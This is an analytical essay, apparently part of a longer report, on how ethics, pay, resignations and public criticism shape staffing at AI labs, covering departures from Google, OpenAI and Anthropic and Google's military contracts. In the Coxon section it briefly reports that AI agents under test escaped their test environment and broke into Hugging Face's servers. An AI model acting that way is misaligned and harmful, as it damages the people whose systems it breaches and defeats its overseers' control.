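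Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested whether an employer's ethics could attract more applicants and compared the effect with that of higher pay. They set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. Each of the 1,103 people who asked for details received a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the letters included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities and that the company charged them only what the work cost.

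| Hourly wage | Applied after the ordinary letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four sentences about the charities raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points. On these figures, mentioning the charities attracted about as many additional applicants as paying $3 more an hour would have.

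The company hired 170 people to record details of street photographs for up to ten days. Recruits who had received the letter about charities worked faster and slightly more accurately. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that these recruits cost the company about 25% less per unit of work. This estimate depends on a model of how workers choose their hours and effort, whereas the experiment measured application rates directly.

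List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced a social-responsibility programme. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Staff at a lab with a reputation for caution could conceivably treat its record as a reason not to worry about a particular contract, although the experiment did not test this.

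### The price of research freedom

Researchers also care about what they are allowed to study and publish. How much pay they give up for this freedom is hard to measure, because the companies that offer it may also hire the best people. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoids this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person. The participants were biologists in postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs after a doctorate.

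Suppose two biologists each receive two offers. The figures are invented.

| | Firm that allows publishing | Firm that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biologist | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Outstanding biologist | $120,000 | $135,000 |

In the original offers, freedom to publish lowers the ordinary biologist's pay by $10,000 and the outstanding one's by $15,000. But if the outstanding biologist joins the first firm for $120,000 and the ordinary one joins the second for $90,000, comparing their salaries makes freedom to publish seem to raise pay by $30,000.

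The logarithm of the pay offered is roughly *a + bF*, where *a* reflects how much employers value that particular person, *F* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it does not, and *b* is the effect of that freedom on pay. Subtracting the logarithm of one of a person's offers from that of the other removes *a*, so the researcher's ability no longer biases the estimate of *b*. The method cannot remove the effects of other differences between the jobs, such as better equipment or a lower cost of living.

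Stern found that scientists accepted lower pay in return for scientific freedom. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. Burbano cites later research in which more qualified scientists were willing to give up more pay to be able to publish. This suggests that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing would have made good researchers more expensive to keep, even if none of them objected to its customers.

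High-ability science and engineering graduates at startups earn about 20% less than their peers at established firms, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*. They particularly value autonomy and the chance to work on the latest technology. These graduates resemble lab staff more closely than data-entry workers do, but their preferences could discourage resignations as well as encourage them. A researcher who will accept less money to work on the latest technology may also put up with an objectionable contract, because few employers outside the frontier labs can offer comparable work.

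### Pay and sorting in work that people consider immoral

Giving to charity is not the opposite of selling weapons, and people may avoid a bad employer more strongly than they seek out a good one. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied this aversion directly. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

**wage − cost of effort − (aversion × perceived immorality) ≥ value of the outside option**

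People differ in how averse they are to work they consider immoral. The more immoral a job seems, the fewer people will do it at a given wage, so employers have to pay more. The least averse people take the job. If most workers care little about morality, the extra pay is negligible.

Schneider and colleagues first compared wages in Swiss industries with how moral the public considered each industry. People rated weapons manufacturing, the tobacco trade and lending among the least moral.

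| Industries chosen by | Moral ratings from | Extra pay for each standard deviation of perceived immorality |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 177 students | 14.8% |
| Research assistants who did not know the question | 45 students | 7.4% |
| The same research assistants | 303 people from the wider population | 9.1% |

These figures only approximate a compensating differential of the kind described earlier. They adjust for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, and for the industry's size and sales, but jobs in finance or tobacco may still pay more for reasons unrelated to morality.

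The researchers therefore created small labour markets in a laboratory, where they could change the morality of a job and keep everything else the same. Before the first experiment, 240 participants, mainly students, played a dice game in which they could lie for money at a charity's expense. About 27% lied at least once. Participants then competed for jobs as advisers, which involved giving harmless advice in some markets and, in others, recommending an option that cost the client money and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria.

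Nearly everyone was willing to give the harmless advice. In the markets for harmful advice, participants who had lied in the dice game sought work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The harmful job paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more per round, while the wage for the harmless one fell towards 2.90 francs. The gap grew over 15 rounds, even though those who refused the work could see others repeatedly earning the higher wage.

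People who refused may have hoped to reduce the number of harmful recommendations. A second experiment, with 354 people, tested this by guaranteeing that all the jobs would be filled, by computer players if necessary. In one version, workers had to spread false information about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Those who took the job could reduce the amount transferred by giving up 0.20 francs of their pay. Someone who cared only about consequences therefore had a good reason to take the job.

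The more honest participants sought the harmful work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had lied. One person left the experiment over moral concerns, giving up substantial earnings while knowing that the donations would not change. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 59% more than a version that moved money to the gun-safety group. That beneficial version paid no less than a neutral job, so participants evidently disliked doing harm more than they valued doing good.

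These results are relevant to the argument that resigning is pointless because the lab will hire someone else. Some participants refused harmful work even when someone else was certain to do it, and some engineers would probably do the same. An employer cannot persuade those engineers just by pointing out that a competitor would take the contract.

The second experiment also suggests that a lab researchers regard as reckless may struggle to recruit the safety staff who would do most to make it safer. When honest participants took a job, they paid to improve the outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. But they were also more likely to avoid the harmful job, where they could have reduced the damage.

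However, people who accepted the harmful job behaved better than the model predicted. They paid to improve the outcome 17 percentage points more often than people in the beneficial job. Higher wages may have made this easier to afford, or people may have wanted to feel less guilty. So even if a company's critics don't work there, its staff won't necessarily take every opportunity to do harm.

### What AI professionals thought of military work

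The participants in these experiments knew which jobs would hurt a charity, whereas AI professionals have disagreed about whether military work is wrong. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. After widely publicized employee protests, the researchers wanted to know whether the rest of the industry shared the protesters' views. The title quotes one person's reason for accepting Defense Department work and another's reason for refusing it.

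Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reports that about 38% of respondents were positive about working on defense projects, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. The sample was small enough that the larger figures could be off by seven or eight percentage points by chance alone, but the objectors were clearly a minority. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with another and reports that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Defense Department projects. Their views varied with how the military would use the technology.

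*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, especially logistics software. A lab's staff could therefore favour a logistics contract and strongly oppose a weapons contract, and a single survey question about "military work" would not show this difference.

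Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the labs' large military contracts, so they are evidence of earlier attitudes. At the time, an engineer could often choose between a logistics project and a weapons project. Someone who trains a general model today may be contributing to both, and "any lawful use" terms let the customer decide how the model is used. This could increase opposition to military work, because staff can't be sure they are helping only with logistics, or reduce it, because each engineer is further from any particular use.

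The surveys don't show how many lab employees would object in late 2026. The open letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed earlier in the year is more recent, but the number of signatures doesn't reliably indicate how many of their colleagues agreed.

### How an employer can end up with fewer objectors

If people who object to a lab's work leave or never apply, the lab may have to pay higher salaries, but its staff will also have fewer objections to the work. Hirschman's warning about losing the best critics concerned existing members. A lab can also end up without such critics because they never apply, even if nobody resigns.

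How much more the lab has to pay depends on how many suitable people remain. Suppose it needs 1,000 engineers, and 1,500 qualified people would normally work there at the going rate. If a quarter refuse because of a military contract, 1,125 remain, and the lab does not need to raise pay. But suppose it also needs 40 specialists, and only 48 people are suitable. If a quarter of them refuse, the lab is four short. It has to offer enough to persuade four of the objectors, and may have to give the other 36 the same raise to keep them content.

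The lab may be able to afford even a general pay rise. If 1,000 engineers each cost $600,000 a year, paying them all 10% more would cost $60 million a year. The military contract in the earlier example was worth $240 million to the lab, including the business it would lose by refusing, so the lab would do better to sign unless the higher pay lasted more than four years. It could limit the extra pay to new recruits or people working on the contract.

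The employer would then have little reason to fear a protest, because most people who would have joined one would be working elsewhere. The company's critics would have helped raise the pay of those who disagreed with them. Schneider and colleagues point out that this rewards the workers least concerned about doing harm.

However, workers sort into the firms they prefer slowly and incompletely. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) estimate from Swedish administrative records that workers differ considerably in which firms they prefer, and that these preferences lead to "meaningful but imperfect sorting". Some people stay with an employer they dislike because they need the money, want to live nearby or have not found anything better. Others joined before the company did anything they objected to.

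Employees who joined under an earlier policy matter a good deal at the labs, which can change their policies faster than they replace their staff. Someone who joined Google after it gave up Project Maven could reasonably have expected it to avoid similar work. When the company later signed a contract for classified use of Gemini, it still employed people it had recruited under a different policy. Such employees probably have the most leverage soon after a change like this, before those who object have left.

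Sorting also hurts a company more if the objectors are unusually good at their jobs. Burbano's top-rated workers responded most to the charity message, and Hedblom and colleagues attracted applicants who were more productive. But the first result comes from people interpreting images for a few cents, and the second from people entering data. Neither shows that the best AI researchers are the most likely to refuse military work.

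### From applicants to researchers already in post

The percentages in these experiments can't simply be applied to lab salaries. Suppose an engineer on $1 million a year would accept 12% less, or $120,000, to work for a better employer, the same discount as in Burbano's first experiment. The engineer described earlier, who received shares in Anthropic in 2024, would forfeit $16.5 million by leaving a year early, more than 130 times as much. A recent recruit with $1 million in stock units would forfeit $250,000, or about two years of the discount, so ethics could plausibly decide whether the recruit leaves.

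None of the experiments tested people rich enough to live on their savings. The Swiss wage figures come from real jobs, but they describe average workers in whole industries, most of whom are not rich and do not receive large share awards.

The experiments also leave out much of what happens inside a company. An applicant who dislikes an employer can choose another without explaining the decision to anyone. A researcher already at a lab may be reluctant to leave friends on the team, a half-finished project or a manager they do not want to let down. But a researcher may also know things about a model's testing that no applicant could learn from a recruitment letter, and alarming knowledge of that kind could affect the decision far more than four sentences about charities.

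The evidence on reputation is especially limited. Schneider and colleagues showed participants one another's photographs and a record of who had taken which jobs, which gave them a reason to worry about what others thought of them. Because the researchers did this in every version of the experiments, they could not measure how much publicity affected people's choices. The participants were also mostly strangers, whereas AI researchers often know people at several labs and may need their help to find the next job. Colleagues' approval or disapproval could therefore matter much more to them.

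Surveys of stated intentions have a different weakness. Burbano notes that people's answers to hypothetical questions do not always match what they do, particularly when the question lets them appear generous. Schneider and colleagues are more optimistic about questions on job choice, citing two studies in which stated preferences predicted where people later worked. In their own data, participants who did more of the harmful work in the laboratory said they were more willing to work in industries that other people considered immoral.

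This is reasonable evidence that people who say they would avoid a weapons company will tend to apply elsewhere, but weaker evidence that lab employees who say they would resign over a weapons contract will do so. A graduate can avoid an employer by not applying, while an employee who threatens to resign has to follow through, often after the employer has offered a transfer or a raise.

The surveys of AI professionals did not include a question about quitting. CSET asked people how they felt about working on Defense Department projects themselves. Someone who would refuse such work might be content to stay at a company where others did it, especially if a manager let them work on something else. So the quarter or so who disliked the idea are best understood as people who might ask for a different assignment, and probably far fewer were prepared to leave.

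## What happened to people who resigned publicly

A few lab employees have resigned over safety or research ethics and explained why in public. Most of the well-known ones found other work or did not need it. People who criticised a lab while still employed there had more mixed results, and several lost their jobs.

The table lists the best-known cases since 2020, including two dismissals at Google. It leaves out people who resigned over military contracts, such as Alex Turner, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind and Caitlin Kalinowski at OpenAI.

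| Person | Left | Main reason or dispute | Next job or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 | Demand to retract a paper | Founded a research institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, February 2021 | Fired after the same dispute | Hugging Face |
| Samy Bengio | Google, April 2021 | "Other opportunities" | Apple |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about risk | Retirement |
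| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence in the company | Founded a forecasting non-profit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Poetry degree |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, August 2026 | Doubted that the company does good | Unclear |
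| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to superintelligence | Non-profit work |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Safety research falling behind | Unclear |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Careless company culture | Unclear |

### Google and OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In November 2020 a manager, Megan Kacholia, demanded that Gebru retract a paper she and Mitchell had written with colleagues, which criticised a technology behind some of Google's search results. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to agree a leaving date if Google refused them. Google refused and ended her employment at once. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that Gebru called this a firing, while Google called it accepting her resignation. An employee who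 threatens to leave may therefore have to go sooner than planned and lose any shares that would have vested in the meantime.

Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she had copied confidential documents. It also moved the rest of the team to another manager, which reduced the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, who had managed both women. He resigned in April. In his farewell email he praised his colleagues and did not mention the dispute, so it is unclear how much the dispute influenced his decision.

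All three were working somewhere new within about a year. The disputed paper came out in March 2021 and probably reached many more readers than it would have if Google had approved it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, risked even less by resigning. He was 75 when he left Google and did not need another employer. Lichtenberg notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. But Hinton also said that Google had acted responsibly, which gave the company little reason to change.

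Jan Leike was more critical of his employer. He had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his reasons for resigning in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but, according to later reporting, never provided it. After Leike left, the company dissolved the team.

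Jan Leike joined Anthropic, a rival lab, to do similar work within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including co-founder John Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's internal critics therefore ended up working for a competitor.

Safety leaders continued to leave OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led preparations for highly capable AI, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another safety team, Mission Alignment. There is no clear evidence that any of these resignations made OpenAI delay a model. The clearest change after the 2024 departures was to the exit agreements described earlier.

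Hitzig and Sharma resigned in the same week of February 2026. Hitzig explained her reasons in The New York Times. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she feared that an advertising business built on the medical fears and relationship problems users had confided to ChatGPT would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them. She objected to a specific plan, which OpenAI could have dropped. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no examples, so it was hard to tell what he wanted Anthropic to change.

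### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was less senior than most of these people. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and had worked in commodity trading before he joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked there on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he believed was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

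Coxon stayed at Anthropic for four months. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Coxon told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job, but he said that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". He also met Kokotajlo, who thought Coxon was right to quit.

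An Anthropic researcher announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

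The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to push companies to cut corners. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction. Most of the whistleblower laws described earlier would have done little for a pre-training researcher with no particular misconduct to report.

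Coxon left Anthropic two months before his six-month vesting cliff and gave up all his shares in the company. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a reason to doubt that his warnings about powerful AI were a form of advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too, so the post was against his financial interests.

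More than 100 million people saw Coxon's statement within days. Leike's explanation for leaving OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter about one million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing. Americans had turned against new data centres in early 2026, so many were already suspicious of the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show that he was better informed than Hinton or Leike. Lichtenberg's explanation also implies that the next researcher to resign cannot count on similar attention.

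Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown that month, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Dario Amodei's proposal for independent evaluations and more coordination between labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*.

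In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with delaying its next big pre-training run, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to Coxon. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people two months earlier, and more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their tests. His resignation probably made it harder for executives to say nothing, but they might have taken many of the same steps without it.

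### Critics who kept their jobs, and three who did not

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

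There is no report that Anthropic punished any of them, but they had several advantages. Two of them led teams and would be hard to replace, and firing any of them would have made Coxon's warning more convincing. Marks said he was speaking only for himself. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). They revealed no secrets, and Amodei himself called for slower development within days.

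An Anthropic employee can apparently say bluntly what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says more politely. Accusing Amodei of breaking a promise or publishing an embarrassing test result might be much riskier.

At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, almost the same estimate as Hubinger's. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang warned that racing to build AI that improves itself was dangerous. OpenAI fired all three safety researchers about three weeks later, as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports.

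The timing is suspicious, but there may be another explanation. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model design details to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to that person. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also mentions the researchers' claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

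OpenAI denied that it had punished the three safety researchers for speaking out and said that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record.

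OpenAI had fired another outspoken employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He had complained to the board about weak security, and he said the company told him it was firing him for sharing a document with outside researchers. He went on to found an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by the following year.

The latest dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking, whatever actually happened. A researcher who works with outside evaluators has to decide every week how much to tell them. If that researcher is also a public critic, an ordinary misjudgement could start to look like grounds for dismissal. The three wrote that the company's abrupt handling of the matter was "chilling the open culture" it had once prized. The effect depends on what their former colleagues, who have said nothing in public, believe happened.

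### How other people judge those who leave

People worried about AI risk have generally treated departures as courageous. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that Kokotajlo replied "Thank you!" to Coxon's post. When David Robinson left OpenAI, the researcher J. Nathan Matias called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew. Matias (2026) wrote that if such a person had decided a problem was too deep to solve from inside, others should notice and act. By this reasoning, a resignation is most persuasive when it comes from someone who rarely resigns in protest.

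Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft its main policy on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company released systems first and strengthened safeguards when problems appeared, and that AI needed the kind of care found in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to.

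The experience that made his criticism credible also made him useful in his job. thezvi similarly argued that the three dismissals left OpenAI with three fewer good safety researchers, whoever was at fault.

Several journalists criticized Sharma's resignation letter for being vague. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found it "painfully devoid of specifics", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked his plan to study poetry. Sharma had not expected so much attention. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet. Tech Brew (2026) took that month's departures more seriously and saw so many in a short time as a sign of a bigger ethical problem.

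Public resignations may also lose their effect when the critics are careful. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson began his essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché". Each new resignation with a similar warning probably adds less to what the public knows, unless the person can describe something new.

Critics also examine what leavers do with their money. At Stanford University on 9 November, Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but seemed reluctant to part with them. "I like money, bro," he said. After people ridiculed him on social media, he promised to donate all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had already given up his Anthropic shares, which was more than most leavers had done. Axios notes that others who resigned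 over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their vested stock.

Employers have the strongest reason to see a public critic as disloyal, and they can contest the critic's account, as Google did when Gebru left. Tech Brew reports that after two xAI co-founders posted friendly farewells, Elon Musk also offered a different version, suggesting that he had pushed them out. When accounts conflict, future employers may not know whom to believe.

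A rival lab may be more forgiving of someone who publicly criticised a competitor. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so they were unlikely to hold Leike's criticism of that company against him. Someone who criticises every lab cannot benefit in this way. Coxon said that he was leaving the industry altogether, and he now hopes to work for a non-profit, possibly on forecasting, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). No lab is publicly known to have rejected an applicant because of a resignation letter, but labs seldom explain rejections.

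### Disapproval of those who stay

Staying can also damage a person's reputation, at least among people who think the labs are dangerous. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Colleagues may see an employee who admits to a 10% risk of extinction as honest, but people outside the lab may find it monstrous that the employee keeps working there.

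In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, urged the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that OpenAI had shown it could not be trusted, and that listing its jobs gave it free recruits and some respectability. The charity kept listing some of OpenAI's safety and security roles. Its guide to AI companies leaves individuals to decide whether to work at one, because the same company may offer some jobs that reduce risk and others that increase it.

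On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement makes it harder for a worried researcher at Anthropic to point to the company's reputation as the careful lab. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so some presumably had other complaints.

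People who work at the labs usually defend their choice by pointing to its effects. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he expected to do some good by helping shape Claude's character.

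The work of the three researchers OpenAI fired is some of the best evidence for staying at a lab. A commentator thezvi quotes says they were central to the July letter, to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and to a campaign for models that people can monitor. They could not have done much of this from a university, but they also depended on an employer that could end the work at any time.

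Zarkesh doubts that people inside a lab can judge such arguments fairly. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about 22 months after joining. If his shares were vesting monthly over four years, he would have forfeited more than half of them. He still believes that Anthropic attracts altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

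Zarkesh objects that Anthropic's reasoning encourages suspicion of its rivals. If Anthropic should lead because its rivals are reckless, evidence that they have become more careful weakens the case for Anthropic moving fast. An employee who has built an identity around doing good then has a personal reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh says he did not realize how much this had affected him until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

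He worries that this distrust will make it harder for Anthropic to accept a shared limit on the pace of AI development. Someone who has given up a well-paid job has a reason to believe that leaving was right. His account is still useful because colleagues' approval seems to have influenced him more than any explicit threat from the company.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

Economists know more about employees who expose fraud than about those who resign publicly. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, a larger share than auditors or the financial regulator. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

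This looks much worse than what happened to people who resigned from AI labs, but the two groups are not directly comparable because an employer cannot fire someone who has already left. Lab employees who spoke out while still employed are a better comparison. Of the eight discussed most closely here, five lost their jobs (Gebru, Mitchell, Korbak, Balesni and Wang) and three did not (Hubinger, Marks and Benton). Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, and journalists are more likely to notice critics who are fired than critics who are ignored.

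The kind of accusation also matters. A fraud whistleblower accuses particular managers of breaking the law, and may send them to prison. Most of the lab critics accused whole companies of taking excessive but legal risks, sometimes in words that executives had used themselves. Many of the fraud whistleblowers also had to change industry or move to another town. Leike could join a competitor in the same city because it wanted his skills and wanted to be known for taking safety seriously.

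Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money the government recovers, and such cases are especially common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Someone who reports a legal but dangerous practice at a frontier lab will not usually receive such a reward.

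### People the record leaves out

Nearly everyone in the table was a well-known researcher, had led a team or had worked at one of the most sought-after companies. Coxon comes closest to an ordinary employee, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher". Even he had three years of experience in pre-training, a skill few people have, and OpenAI shares that could be worth a lot of money.

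There is much less evidence about people without these advantages. One little-known employee published a farewell on Substack, *Saying Goodbye*, after leaving Anthropic with burnout. The post mentions exhaustion and worries about job losses, data centres and the climate, but its author still hoped that Anthropic would succeed. A newspaper looking for whistleblowers would have little reason to cover this departure, and researchers studying resignations over safety might not know whether to count it.

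Cases in which resigning publicly damaged someone's career are even harder to find. A junior engineer who resigned over safety, applied to 30 companies and lost a work visa would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, as would a policy adviser whose old manager gave a lukewarm reference. The published cases are reasonable evidence that a respected researcher such as Jan Leike can criticise a lab and still have a career, but they don't show that an engineer with a year's experience could do the same.

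## Google from Project Maven to the classified Gemini contract

Google's staff have protested against military work several times since 2018, winning the first dispute and losing most of the later ones. Following one company over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different labs, but Google's business, its rivals and the American government all changed a lot in those eight years.

### Project Maven

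Google began work on Project Maven in 2017, and most of its employees found out from press reports the following March. The Pentagon wanted software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, so analysts would not have to watch all of it. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, but leaked internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year.

About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the Project Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

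Google could easily have replaced a dozen people, so the resignations alone probably did not make it back down. The letter was more worrying, because it suggested that many others were unhappy and that the company might have trouble recruiting. Google also had little to lose by backing down, since it only had to let a small contract run out.

Some engineers withheld their work instead of leaving. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine people in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive data physically separate from other customers' data. Google postponed the project, although it needed the feature to compete for some military contracts. Other engineers could presumably have built it, but managers would have had to order them to during a company-wide revolt.

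A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been the main reason.

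Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed the pledge personally.

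### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

Google returned to defence work gradually. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. By then it had also joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI.

In April 2024, employees protesting against Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), and then fired more. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

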